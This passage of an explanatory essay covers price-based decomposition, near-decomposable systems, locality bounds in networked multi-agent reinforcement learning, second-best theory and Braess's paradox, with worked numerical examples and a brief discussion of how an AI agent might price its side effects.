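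The gap matters less when many parts share few resources. Udell and Boyd show that it is small if the terms are not too far from convex and there are not too many shared limits. With one limit, the gap is no larger than the worst single part could cause, however many parts there are. A bakery with hundreds of roasts and casseroles would therefore have a gap of at most 28, the score of one casserole. A gap of that size is serious for a kitchen with one oven but negligible for a bakery whose total score runs into the thousands.

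Ties cause a different problem: even the right price may not determine who bakes. If two dishes each score exactly 3 points for every hour in the oven, both cooks want the whole oven at any price below 3, and neither wants any of it at a price above 3. At exactly 3, the right price, they don't care how much time they get. Boyd and colleagues note that the parts' choices are sure to approach the best plan when the costs are strictly convex, which rules out constant rates like these.

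### Decisions over time

George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published an early method of this kind in 1960, for problems in which all the values and limits are linear. In Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, the coordinator keeps a list of complete plans for each part and finds the best weighted mixture that fits the shared limits. This calculation also produces prices. Solving each part separately at those prices gives a new plan, which the coordinator adds to the list if it would improve the mixture. The process stops when none of the new plans would improve it.

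The method suits weakly coupled Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process models repeated choices in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Several such processes are weakly coupled if only a shared resource links them. For example, ten machines, each with five states of wear, have nearly 9.8 million joint states. If only a shared repair crew links them, putting a price on the crew's time splits the problem into ten problems with five states each. The coordinator then mixes the resulting maintenance policies so that average demand for the crew fits the supply.

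Mixing can close a duality gap if the limit applies only on average. Suppose the kitchen has a larger oven but can afford fuel for an average of only 8 oven hours a day. It can bake the roast every day and add the casserole on three days out of eight, for an average score of 30.5. It couldn't do this under a hard limit of 8 oven hours each day.

### A market inside one agent

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that a goal pursued as a means to something else comes with implicit limits on interfering with other such goals. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that prices could provide these limits. He imagined himself as an artificial general intelligence running many robots, with too little computing power to plan all their movements together. He would set up an internal market with prices for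 iron ore, robot-hours and everything else, look through his decisions for ways to "make money" locally, and update the prices as he went. He would also invent allowances for side effects such as pollution, and price any new side effect as soon as he noticed it.

This is close to dual decomposition, and Byrnes is right that it is easier inside one mind than between people. Suppose the two cooks really pay for their hours. If the first cook asks for 5, she scores 35, pays 10 and keeps 25. If she asks for only 4, total demand at a price of zero falls to 8 hours, so she pays nothing and keeps 32. The cooks' combined score drops from 50 to 48. A single agent that cares about both dishes has no reason to understate demand in this way when it calculates for one of them.

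Byrnes also gives a less convincing example from ordinary firms. A couch that takes up 4 of a warehouse's 4,000 square metres would account for 0.1% of the upkeep costs. But this is an average cost, not a shadow price. If the warehouse is half empty, the couch displaces nothing, so the shadow price of its space is zero. If it is full, the shadow price may be far more than 0.1% of the upkeep.

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, replied that Byrnes was mostly right but that some side effects may be harder to price than to avoid. His example was damage to reputation in a civilisation that responds to the agent in complex and chaotic ways. An agent might do better to start from a cautious rule and check possible exceptions one at a time against their predicted effect on the whole.

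The oven examples support Harms on this point. Suppose a customer tolerates four late deliveries a year and leaves after the fifth. After two late deliveries, the price of one more is zero, so two departments could each decide that two further delays cost nothing and together lose the customer. A limit of four prevents this without anyone working out what the customer's trust is worth. Prices might still help decide which department gets the remaining delays, much like Byrnes's pollution allowances. But somebody has to decide how many allowances to issue, and that requires an estimate of the harm. An internal market saves the agent much of the work of combining what it knows, but it doesn't reveal side effects the agent has missed.

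### What the welfare theorems guarantee

Another commenter offered Byrnes a proof based on the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. The commenter claimed that any optimal allocation of scarce resources is equivalent to a free market if people prefer more to less and nobody's demand depends on what others have. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green's *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), a standard graduate textbook, supports a narrower claim.

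According to the first theorem, a market equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing. The theorem assumes that people always prefer some slightly different bundle of goods to the one they have, that they take prices as given, and that every effect that matters has a market. It doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists or that it maximizes total value. Under the second theorem, prices can support any Pareto-efficient allocation, given suitable transfers of wealth. This requires convex preferences and production, a condition the commenter left out, and the casserole shows why that condition matters. For an internal market whose scores add up, the more relevant guarantee is the argument that no plan for the oven can score above 50.

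The commenter also said that the allocation problem may have no solution if one person's demand depends on another's, but the example given does have one. In it, a rich person wants a designer handbag only if a poorer person lacks one, while the poorer person wants one only if the rich person has one. The two will keep changing their minds, so the market has no equilibrium. But there are only four ways to give or withhold the two handbags, so a planner with any consistent ranking of the four can find a best one.

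Lionel McKenzie proved in 1955 that an equilibrium can still exist when consumers' preferences depend on one another. The more general problem is that the equilibrium may be inefficient, as it was for the two factories burning soft coal. Charging each factory 20 for the damage to its neighbour would stop both from switching. This is what Byrnes means by pricing the side effect.

The commenter's other example was a pair of social media platforms, each worth more to its users when more people join. A high enough price on either platform moves everyone to the other, so prices can support both outcomes, and someone still has to compare their total value to find the better one. The commenter added that there would be exactly one equilibrium price if demands were independent. The theorems don't guarantee this, because price changes also change sellers' wealth, which alone can produce several equilibria.

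## How weak must the links between parts be?

Parts are rarely exactly separable, and prices cover only the interactions that somebody has noticed. An agent therefore often has to ask how much it loses by treating a part as separate. Weak links to the rest reduce the loss, but it also depends on how far ahead the agent looks and on whether effects shrink or grow as they spread.

### Four rooms in two pairs

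Herbert Simon and Albert Ando gave the classic answer for linear systems in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). A system is nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates this with a perfectly insulated building, in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to reach the same temperature as each other.

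A simple example is a house with four rooms, a warm pair and a cold pair. Within a pair, each room's temperature moves towards the other's at a rate of 1 per hour times the gap between them. One room of the warm pair also exchanges heat with one room of the cold pair, but at only 0.01 per hour times the gap. No heat leaves the house.

The temperatures of both rooms in a pair change, so the gap between them closes at a rate of 2 per hour and falls to about a third of its size in half an hour. Only one room in each pair exchanges heat with the other pair, and it shares every change with its partner, so each pair's average temperature moves at a rate of 0.005 per hour. The gap between the two averages therefore closes at a rate of 0.01 per hour and takes about 100 hours to fall to a third of its size.

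| Hours | Warm pair (°C) | Cold pair (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 and 16.0 | 10.0 and 10.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 and 19.8 | 10.1 and 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 and 16.8 | 13.2 and 13.1 |
| 500 | 15.0 and 15.0 | 15.0 and 15.0 |

For the first two hours, a householder could predict the warm pair's temperatures quite well without knowing that the cold pair exists. Over the following days, she would need to know the cold pair's average temperature, but not how the heat is divided between its rooms. Starting the warm pair at 20 and 20 degrees instead of 24 and 16 would change no room's temperature by more than about 0.01 degrees after the first few hours. Simon and Ando proved the general result that each part behaves almost as if it were alone in the short run, and responds only to aggregates of the others in the long run.

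However, weakening the link only delays side effects. Suppose the householder heats the warm pair by 2 degrees. After an hour the cold pair is only 0.01 degrees warmer than it would have been, but eventually it is a full degree warmer. If the link were ten times weaker, the same thing would happen ten times more slowly. Something else has to remove the side effect. If every room also lost its extra warmth to the outdoors at 10% an hour, the heating would never warm the cold pair by more than about 0.035 degrees.

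The agent also has to compare the strength of the link with how quickly each part settles. Suppose a watchman patrols two wings of a building, each with a lobby and a store. Every minute he moves between the two rooms of his wing with probability 0.5, and from either store he crosses to the other wing's lobby with probability 0.01. A model of one wing alone predicts that he spends half of his time there in the lobby, which is close to the true share of 50.5%. But if he moved between the rooms of a wing with probability only 0.02, the same rate of crossing would raise the true share to 60%.

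Pierre-Jacques Courtois, who applied the theory to computer systems in *Decomposability* (1977), gave error bounds for random processes like this one. The error is of the same order as the largest probability of leaving a part in one step, if this probability is small compared with how fast the parts settle.

### Looking only k links away

Many systems do not fall into blocks. In a road network, each junction affects the next, so effects can spread through the whole city. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) analysed such networks in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, with examples from traffic signals, wireless communication and epidemics. In their basic model, each agent has a state, such as the queue at its junction, and chooses its action based on that state alone. Its next state depends on its action, its current state and its neighbours' current states. At every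 step it earns a reward between 0 and r, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than 1.

Suppose an agent estimates the value of its own position while ignoring everything more than k links away. Its error is at most

r/(1 − γ) · γ^(k+1)

The proof takes three steps:

1. Influence crosses one link per step, so agents more than k links away cannot affect this agent's reward before step k + 1.
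2. From then on, they can change each reward by at most r.
3. The discounted sum of those changes is at most r(γ^(k+1) + γ^(k+2) + …), which equals the bound.

With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10. The bound falls from about 3.1 at k = 10 to about 0.05 at k = 50. With γ = 0.99, ignoring everything beyond 50 links could still misstate the value by up to 60% of its maximum.

This bound comes entirely from discounting, so it holds however strong the links are. Even if a neighbour fully determined the agent's next state, effects from far away would arrive late, and discounting gives late effects little weight. A householder could use the bound to justify ignoring the cold pair only if she cared little about next week's temperature.

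To improve the whole network, an agent must also account for its effect on others. Qu and colleagues have each agent add up the estimated values of everyone within k links and adjust its policy in the direction that raises the sum. Their bound on the error in this direction shrinks by the same factor γ with each link added to k, but it is larger by a factor that includes another 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If an agent's estimated slope is larger than this bound, a small enough adjustment by that agent raises the value of the whole network.

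Influence spreads faster when agents react to their neighbours. Suppose each signal responds to the queues at neighbouring junctions and also changes those queues directly. Influence can then cross two links in one step, because a queue affects the signal at the next junction, which affects the queue at the junction beyond it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*, show that influence then decays by a factor of √γ per link. The agent has to look about twice as far for the same guarantee, roughly 100 links instead of 50 in the example. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) also finds that coupling between policies speeds up the spread.

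Influence still crosses about one link per step if agents read their neighbours' states but each agent's action affects only its own next state. *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the original bound in a model of this type. Each agent also learns which variables within k links can affect its reward soon enough to matter. Dropping the other variables at most doubles the bound.

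An agent with limited capacity may do worse by considering more of the network. In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of machines in which each machine's health depends on its neighbours. In lines of 8 to 64 machines, agents that looked one link away and summarised what they saw in 16 numbers each earned a reward of about 0.68 per step. Agents that looked three links away with the same 16 numbers earned about 0.39, with wide variation between runs. With 32 numbers, both groups earned about 0.68.

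### When the links themselves weaken effects

Discounting cannot help an agent that cares about average performance over the long run. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* that effects in this setting need not fade with distance at all, because such problems can encode hard puzzles like graph colouring. For example, if neighbouring houses in a street must differ in colour and there are only two colours, painting one house settles the colour of every other, however long the street is.

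The 2020 paper gives a condition that rules this out. For each agent, take the largest change in the probabilities of its next state that each neighbour could cause by being in a different state. Add these up, together with the largest change that the agent's own state and action could cause. If the sum is at most some ρ below 1 for every agent, then ignoring everything beyond k links misstates the agent's value by at most

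r/(1 − ρ) · ρ^(k+1)

The formula is the same as before, but ρ now measures the strength of the links. If the agent also discounts, γρ replaces ρ. With γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and k = 10, the bound falls from 3.1 to about 0.0003.

Suppose an infection spreads on a grid where each site has four neighbours. At each step, an infected site passes the infection to each neighbour with probability β and recovers with probability 0.5. A site's own state can change its chance of being infected at the next step by up to 0.5, and each neighbour's state can change it by up to β, so the sum is 0.5 + 4β. This is less than 1 only if β is below 0.125. An infected site then infects fewer than one other on average before it recovers, so the condition for ignoring distant sites also ensures that outbreaks die out.

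The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary, because it assumes that agents might choose the actions that affect others most, even if they never do. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) separates three quantities: how strongly states affect next states, how strongly actions affect next states, and how strongly each agent's policy reacts to states. Suppose one agent's next state copies another agent's action. The older condition treats this link as being as strong as possible, but if the other agent's action barely depends on its own state, a disturbance to that state has little effect on the first agent.

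Chakraborty and colleagues combine the three quantities in a matrix H, whose entries bound how much one agent's state can influence another's next state. Effects fade if the spectral radius of H, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. This can hold even when some row sums exceed 1, for example when strong influence runs in only one direction. With γ = 0.99 and a spectral radius of 0.5, the decay factor falls to 1% within about 7 links, compared with about 458 from discounting alone.

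An agent that applies the new test to its links once and then keeps improving its policy may invalidate the result. A policy that reacts sharply to small differences often earns more reward, but it also passes on more of every disturbance. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail as choices become less random, and suggest setting a minimum level of randomness at which it still holds.

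### When effects grow

Both the theory of Simon and Ando and the bounds for networks can mislead an agent that assumes a small physical effect causes only a small loss. Suppose the cold pair is a food store that is safe up to 5 °C, and that heating the other rooms eventually warms it by 1 degree. If the store starts at 3 °C, the food stays safe, but if it starts at 4.5 °C, all the food spoils. So the agent has to know how close the store is to its limit as well as how much it will warm.

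If the agent doesn't know how close the store is to the temperature at which food spoils, the expected harm from a small rise can still be small. For example, if food spoils above 5 °C and the store is equally likely to be at any temperature between 0 and 5 °C, a rise of 1 degree has a 20% chance of spoiling the food, and a rise of 0.01 degrees has a 0.2% chance. The expected loss shrinks with the side effect, although the actual loss is all or nothing. But if a hundred people each raise the temperature by 0.01 degrees, the total rise is 1 degree, so together they run a 20% risk of losing all the food, even though each could correctly report a tiny effect.

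A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves further on its own. Suppose every site in the epidemic relaxes its precautions slightly to save money, raising β from 0.12 to 0.13. The sum in the condition then rises from 0.98 to 1.02, and nothing guarantees any longer that distant outbreaks will fade. An outbreak may still die out, because infected sites often share neighbours. The guarantee is already weak just below the threshold. When the sum is 0.98, the decay factor takes about 228 links to fall to 1%, compared with about 44 when the sum is 0.9.

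In chaotic systems, even very small differences grow. In the early 1960s, Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer model of the weather with one figure rounded from 0.506127 to 0.506, and the new run soon bore no resemblance to the old one. If a disturbance doubles every day, making a link a hundred times weaker delays the effects by less than a week, and making it a million times weaker delays them by only about 20 days.

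The discounting bound still holds when the system is chaotic, because it already allows distant agents to change every late reward by the full r. The condition on links may also hold, because it concerns probabilities, which may be stable even when individual outcomes are not. For example, moving one card before a thorough shuffle changes who gets which hand but gives nobody better odds. Whether an agent may ignore large effects that are equally likely to help or harm is also a question in ethics.

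### Optimisers with distant targets

We can also expect effects to fade because noise destroys information. In *Bits of Optimization Can Only Be Lost Over A Distance* (2022), John Wentworth measures optimisation in bits, by how far an agent shifts the probabilities of an outcome from their default. He shows that the number of bits cannot increase along a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before.

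For example, suppose a switch is on or off with equal probability by default, and an agent turns it on. This is 1 bit of optimisation. If each relay in a chain copies the position before it correctly 90% of the time, about 0.53 bits remain after one relay, 0.32 after two and less than 0.01 after ten. If the relays are perfect, the whole bit remains however many there are.

The theorem limits how much an agent can steer but not how much harm it can do. Suppose an order to mobilise an army has a one-in-a-million chance of going out by default. An officer who sends it applies about 20 bits of steering, and if the army obeys perfectly, the mobilisation also counts as 20 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, even though a short message has moved a hundred thousand soldiers.

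Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) considers optimisers whose targets are many causal steps away. Noise wipes out most details of such an optimiser's actions along the way, so the optimiser has reason to care about the few that reach the target. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 available actions have no lasting effect beyond ten links, while one sends a signal through an almost perfect channel. An agent that chooses at random has a 0.1% chance of affecting the distant outcome, but an agent that wants to change that outcome will look for the action that works and take it every time.

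An observer who had watched only the random agent would conclude that the links were weak. This limits what we can infer from a 2020 numerical test in which Qu and colleagues found that effects faded in many randomly generated networks. Random networks are a poor guide to telephone lines, markets and chains of command, which people build so that effects will travel. The formal condition on link strengths avoids this problem because it covers every action an agent could take, unlike a test that depends on the current policy.

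Optimisers elsewhere in the system can make a side effect smaller or larger. If the cold pair has a thermostat and a cooler, the heat drifting in will not warm it, although the cooler will use more electricity. A competitor who watches a firm's prices may turn a 1% price cut into a price war. In both cases the size of the side effect depends on the optimiser's aim, and the weakness of the physical link is little guide to that aim.

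### What the agent would have to measure

An agent can start by estimating how fast effects travel, how fast they fade and how far ahead it cares about the result. Short experiments can easily mislead. A householder who heated the warm pair and checked the cold pair an hour later would find a change of 0.01 degrees, too small for most thermometers to detect, although the eventual change is 1 degree. She would have to wait for days, or measure how quickly the house loses heat and calculate the eventual change.

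In a network, the agent needs to know how strong each link is in the worst case. Observation alone cannot establish this, because the worst state may never have occurred during observation. Similarly, Wang and colleagues provide a statistical check on one of the conditions for learning accurate values, but note that it covers only the policies sampled during a run. Their main guarantee also assumes that the agents already know the local dynamics and rewards.

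The agents can check the stricter condition on link strengths without a central overseer. Each agent adds up the influences on itself, and if every sum is at most 0.9, effects fade by at least 10% per link. The weaker condition, on the spectral radius, depends on the whole matrix. Chakraborty and colleagues show how agents can add up all influence within k links by passing k rounds of messages. Influence from further away causes an error whose size depends on the decay rate of the entire network, which agents cannot work out from their own neighbourhood.

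The agent also has to know how close the rest of the system is to any threshold. If it has a good simulation, it can run two copies that differ slightly and see whether the difference shrinks or grows, though this test won't reveal a threshold that the simulation leaves out. The agent also has to check whether anyone in the system, including itself, is trying to affect something far away, and repeat its measurements whenever policies change.

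The discounting bound requires much less: a cap on rewards, a discount factor and a limit on how many links an effect can cross in one step. It is therefore the easiest of these guarantees to obtain. But the discount factor has to reflect how much later outcomes matter. If an engineer chose 0.9 because it made the learning algorithm converge faster, the bound shows only that the algorithm can ignore distant effects, which may still matter to the people who live with them.

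## When does fixing one fault make the whole worse?

The draughty house had two faults that partly offset each other: its draughts and its lack of vents. Once the draughts were sealed, the lack of vents had its full effect. The same thing can happen in a market, a road network or a clock.

### A polluting monopoly

Suppose a single firm makes a chemical. Buyers will pay 12 − Q for the last of Q units, each unit costs the firm 2 to make, and each does 5 worth of damage to people downstream. The whole value is what the chemical is worth to its buyers, minus the production costs and the damage:

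V = 12Q − Q²/2 − 2Q − 5Q = 5Q − Q²/2

This is highest at Q = 5, where V is 12.5.

The firm holds back output to keep its price high, and nobody pays for the damage. A competition authority could let in rivals, who would push the price down to 2. An environment agency could deal with the damage by taxing each unit at 5.

| Reform | Price | Output | Whole value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 12.5 |
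| Competition only | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Tax only | 9.5 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Both | 7 | 5 | 12.5 |

Without a tax, the monopolist earns (10 − Q)Q, which is highest at 5 units. The tax changes this to (5 − Q)Q, which is highest at 2.5 units. Under competition, buyers keep buying until the last unit is worth only its price.

At 5 units, the monopolist charges 7 for a product that costs 2 to make. The markup of 5 happens to equal the damage each unit causes, so buyers already pay the full cost of what they use. If the competition authority judges its work by the gap between price and production cost, cutting the price to 2 improves its own score from 5 to 0 but reduces total value by 12.5.

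The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers in this example, but each reform does harm on its own whenever the damage is between 2.5 and about 6.7 per unit. Competition alone helps if the damage is below 2.5, and the tax alone helps if it is above about 6.7.

If the authority can't end the monopoly, the agency should set its tax at 2d − 10 per unit, where d is the damage each unit does, rather than at d. This is because a monopolist that pays a tax of t per unit makes (10 − t)/2 units, and the best output is 10 − d. The best tax is 6 when the damage is 8, and zero when the damage is 5. When the damage is 3, the agency should pay the polluter a subsidy of 4 per unit. A single tax can fully correct the problem here because only one quantity needs correcting. In a larger system, the agent can usually offset only some of the harm.

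### The general theory of second best

The second best is the best outcome possible when some fault in the system cannot be removed. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published *The General Theory of Second Best* in 1956, after Lipsey noticed that economists working on customs unions and other subjects kept finding the same result without recognising how general it was. Lipsey (2007) acknowledges in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* that Pareto and Samuelson had made similar observations earlier.

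The theory concerns an agent that chooses x₁, …, xₙ to make V as large as possible, subject to a limit G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 on what can exist together. Write Vᵢ and Gᵢ for the rates at which V and G change with xᵢ. At the best point, Vᵢ = λGᵢ for every i, where λ is the shadow price of the limit. Dividing by the same equation for xₙ gives the optimum conditions:

Vᵢ / Vₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

The left side is the amount of good n that an extra unit of good i is worth, and the right side is the amount of good n the agent must give up to get that unit. If the two sides differed, some exchange would raise V.

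Now suppose that something forces one condition to fail, so that V₁/Vₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ for some k other than 1. The agent has to respect this equation as well as the original limit, and the conditions for the best attainable point become

Vᵢ / Vₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ) / (βGₙ + μHₙ)

Here β and μ are the multipliers on the limit and on the fault, and Hᵢ is the rate at which the difference between the two sides of the faulty condition changes with xᵢ. If the fault matters, μ is not zero, and the new condition agrees with the old one only if Hᵢ/Gᵢ = Hₙ/Gₙ. There is no general reason for these ratios to be equal. Each variable now also affects the faulty part of the system, and the agent should usually accept some loss on the variable itself to make use of that effect.

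Lipsey's example is a small country that makes one good and imports two others. Suppose it makes 90 units of X and can trade each unit for one unit of Y or Z. The value of what it consumes is the cube root of X·Y·Z, so the best plan is to consume 30 units of each good, which is worth 30. The optimum conditions are X = Y and X = Z.

The country has a tariff of 100% on Z that it can't remove, and it returns the revenue to its residents. Since Z costs them twice as much as X, they consume half as much of it. The government can still make X equal Y by charging no tariff on Y, but it does better with a tariff of a third:

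| Tariff on Y | X | Y | Z | Whole value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 28.35 |
| 33% | 40 | 30 | 20 | 28.84 |
| None | 36 | 36 | 18 | 28.57 |

We can check that a third is best by substituting X = 2Z. The limit becomes 3Z + Y = 90 and the value becomes the cube root of 2Z²Y, which is highest at Z = 20.

The reason is easier to see if we start with no tariff on Y and add one of 1%. Residents then consume about 0.21 fewer units of Y, 0.14 more of X and 0.07 more of Z. At this point they value a unit of Y and a unit of X equally, so replacing a little Y with X loses them almost nothing. But they value a unit of Z as much as two units of X, and the country gives up only one unit of X to get it, so each extra unit of Z is a gain. As the tariff on Y rises, replacing Y with X loses them more, and when the tariff reaches one third, the extra loss cancels the gain.

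The best tax or subsidy on Y depends on whether people use it in place of the other goods or together with them. Lipsey found that when Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the best tariff on Y lies between zero and the tariff on Z. If people use Y together with Z, as with printers and ink, the government should subsidise Y. If they use Y together with X, it should tax Y more heavily than Z.

The table also shows that the benefit of one partial reform is not a reliable guide to the effect of the next. Cutting the tariff on Y from 100% to 33% is an improvement, but an official who saw that benefit and then cut the tariff to zero would lose about half of the gain.

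Lipsey considers several rules of thumb that might avoid such mistakes and thinks none of them holds generally. One is that two small distortions are better than one large one. In a footnote, he claims as a counterexample that tariffs of 50% on both imports are worse than 100% on one and none on the other. His formula gives the opposite result, with a value for the whole of about 29.4 under the two small tariffs and 28.6 under the large one. The rule fails in his model only once the smaller tariffs exceed about 800%, so it may be a better guide in practice than he suggests.

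### How far the theorem reaches

Lipsey and Lancaster wrote that a second-best optimum is achieved "only by departing from all other optimum conditions". Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, prefers a weaker statement, that the best attainable outcome does not necessarily satisfy as many of the remaining conditions as possible. The weaker statement is the accurate one, because the best attainable outcome sometimes still satisfies the remaining conditions. Even when it doesn't, a step towards them may help, as competition does when pollution is mild. But the agent can't infer that an option is better just because it satisfies more conditions.

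Some of the original conditions can still hold despite a fault elsewhere if the goods they cover are separable from the rest. Suppose the country above adds a fourth good, W, makes 120 units in total, and measures total value as the fourth root of the product of the four quantities. With the same tariff on Z, the best attainable consumption is 40 of X, 30 of Y, 30 of W and 20 of Z. The amounts of Y and W are still equal, as they would be without the tariff, so an official responsible only for the balance between them can follow the original rule without knowing anything about Z. This works because Y and W are separable from the other goods in both value and cost, and because the fault lies outside the pair. The rule for balancing Y against X still fails, since the best amounts of those two goods are no longer equal.

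Work on the exact conditions runs from Davis and Whinston's *Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best* (1962) to Blackorby, Davidson and Schworm's *The validity of piecemeal second-best policy* (1991). Economists disagree about how useful these conditions are. Davis and Whinston hoped to apply second-best rules to one part of the economy and leave the rest alone. Lipsey agrees that parts of an economy that do not affect each other can be reformed separately, but says he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases. An engineer may be better placed than an economist because she can design a machine with separable parts.

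The kind of fault also matters. Suppose the three-good country has a quota of 20 units on imports of Z instead of the tariff. The best plan is then 35 units of X, 35 of Y and 20 of Z. X and Y should match after all, because nothing the government does to Y can change the amount of Z. Under the tariff, that amount responded to the price of Y. An agent facing a fault it can't remove should therefore check whether the faulty quantity changes when it adjusts another part. If that quantity is fixed, the optimum conditions for the other variables still hold, though their amounts may change.

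Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, makes this distinction for political philosophy. He argues that only an obstacle to the right balance between two values triggers the theorem, though people often assume that any obstacle to an ideal does. In his view, a cap on a single value, or a change in how much of one value must be given up for another, leads to the adjustments we would expect. He also argues that the theorem applies to choosing a society's principles as well as the policies that carry them out, because the mathematics does not depend on what the variables stand for.

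That argument seems right, but Wiens's worked example does not support it. He measures equality, freedom and security by e, f and s, takes the value of a society to be e·f·s, and assumes the limit f + e²s² = 1. The ideal balance of freedom with security is then f/s = 2se², and the ideal balance of freedom with equality is f/e = 2es². Wiens supposes that something rules out the first balance and concludes that society should give up the second too, even though nothing prevents that balance. But both equations reduce to f = 2e²s², so a society that breaks one cannot satisfy the other. The trading country is a better example if X, Y and Z stand for three social values that share a budget of 90. A society that has to keep X at twice Z could then still keep X and Y equal, but should not.

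### Is it still worth getting close to the ideal?

Schwarz argues in a blog post, *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, that the theorem does not show that an ideal is useless as a guide when an agent cannot reach it. The theorem concerns the ratios between features that trade off against each other, and those features need not be what makes a state good. Schwarz thinks the best attainable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal if we describe states by features that are valuable in themselves, the values of these features add up, and more of each is always better.

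Whether the original monopoly or competition without a tax looks closer to the ideal depends on how we describe the market. If we describe it by the gains from trade and the damage, the monopoly matches the ideal exactly, with gains of 37.5 and damage of 25, while competition without a tax produces 50 of each. Competition looks closer when we count faults, because it has one and the monopoly has two.

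However, the agent still has to measure closeness correctly. Suppose the value of a state is 10a + b and the ideal has 10 units of each good. An option with 9 of a and 10 of b is one unit short and loses 10 points, while an option with 10 of a and 5 of b is five units short and loses 5. To make the closer option the better one, the agent has to weight each shortfall by its value, and once it does, "closest to the ideal" means little more than "best". Schwarz's argument is a good reason to describe options by what matters in itself, but the agent still has to value them.

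### A new road that slows everyone

Adding a part can also make the whole worse. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a case in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning, half through a northern town and half through a southern one. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. With 2,000 cars on each route, every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

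The council now builds a link from the northern town to the southern one, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver who takes the narrow road to the northern town, the link, and then the other narrow road into the city needs only about 40 minutes, so others copy her. Eventually all 4,000 drivers use both narrow roads, which now take 40 minutes each, and every journey takes 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because going back to a wide road would take 45 + 40 = 85 minutes.

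Judged on its own, the link works perfectly. It would save the first driver 25 minutes, and every commuter uses it. It makes the network as a whole worse because it worsens an existing fault, which is that drivers do not bear the delay they cause to others. On a narrow road with 4,000 cars, one more car delays each of the others by only a hundredth of a minute, but that adds up to 40 minutes.

If the council also charged for this delay, the link would be a small improvement. Suppose each narrow road has a toll that drivers regard as equivalent to 22.5 minutes. Then 500 drivers use the link and 1,750 stay on each of the old routes. The average journey takes about 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link opened.

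The harm also depends on how many people drive. With 2,000 drivers, the same link cuts every journey from 55 minutes to 40. In this network, the link starts to do harm when the number of drivers passes 3,000. A road that helped when it opened could therefore slow everyone down after the suburb grows, and closing it would then shorten their journeys.

### When the agent does not know which way to move

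In all of these examples, someone with a good model could calculate the correction. Often nobody has one. Lipsey discusses a way to reduce the task that the economist Arnold Harberger proposed in 1971. For a small change, the agent needs to consider only those variables that respond to it and that already have a gap between what one more unit is worth and what it costs:

change in V ≈ Σ gapᵢ × change in xᵢ

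In the trading country, a small tariff on Y affects all three goods, but only Z has a gap, so only Z matters. Harberger expected few markets to be relevant. Lipsey is sceptical because he thinks almost every real market has some gap, whether from monopoly, taxes, pollution or poor information. He accepts that analysts can use shadow prices to judge particular projects. In his survey *Second-Best Theory*, Boadway (2017) credits Harberger's approach and cost–benefit analysis with bringing second-best reasoning into the evaluation of public programmes.

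Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that officials who don't know in which direction to depart from a first-best rule should keep to it. He assumed that the value of the whole is concave in the setting they control, so each further step away from the best setting lowers that value by more than the one before. A step in the wrong direction then loses more than an equal step in the right direction gains. Lipsey replies in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* that this reasoning works from any starting point. It would imply that an official who doesn't know which way to move should leave the setting where it is rather than move it to the first-best rule.

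Ng and Lipsey seem to disagree about what the official knows. Suppose the loss is the square of the distance between the setting she chooses and the best one. Her expected loss is then smallest if she chooses the average of the possible best settings, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Ng imagines a perfect economy in which a new fault appears and may shift the best setting either way, so the average is still the first-best rule. Lipsey imagines an economy already full of faults, in which the official thinks the best setting is as likely to be above the present one as below it, so the average is the present setting.

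Lipsey also doubts that the value of the whole is concave everywhere. A tariff on peanuts can't reduce a country's welfare to nothing, and once it has stopped nearly all peanut imports, raising it further does little more damage. On that flatter part of the curve, a step in the right direction gains more than a step in the wrong direction loses, so even a random change brings a gain on average.

To decide whether to trust the present setting, Lipsey's official has to ask how it came about. A tariff that a minister chose by accident a century ago is weak evidence of what the best tariff is. The evidence is much stronger if someone has adjusted the tariff many times and kept what worked.

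### Changing something already tuned

This is the basis of a common argument for caution. Designers, evolution and years of trial and error have tuned many of the things around us, so most changes to them will do harm, particularly through effects that nobody planned. There is a simple way to test how strong this argument is. Let

V = −(x₁² + x₂² + … )

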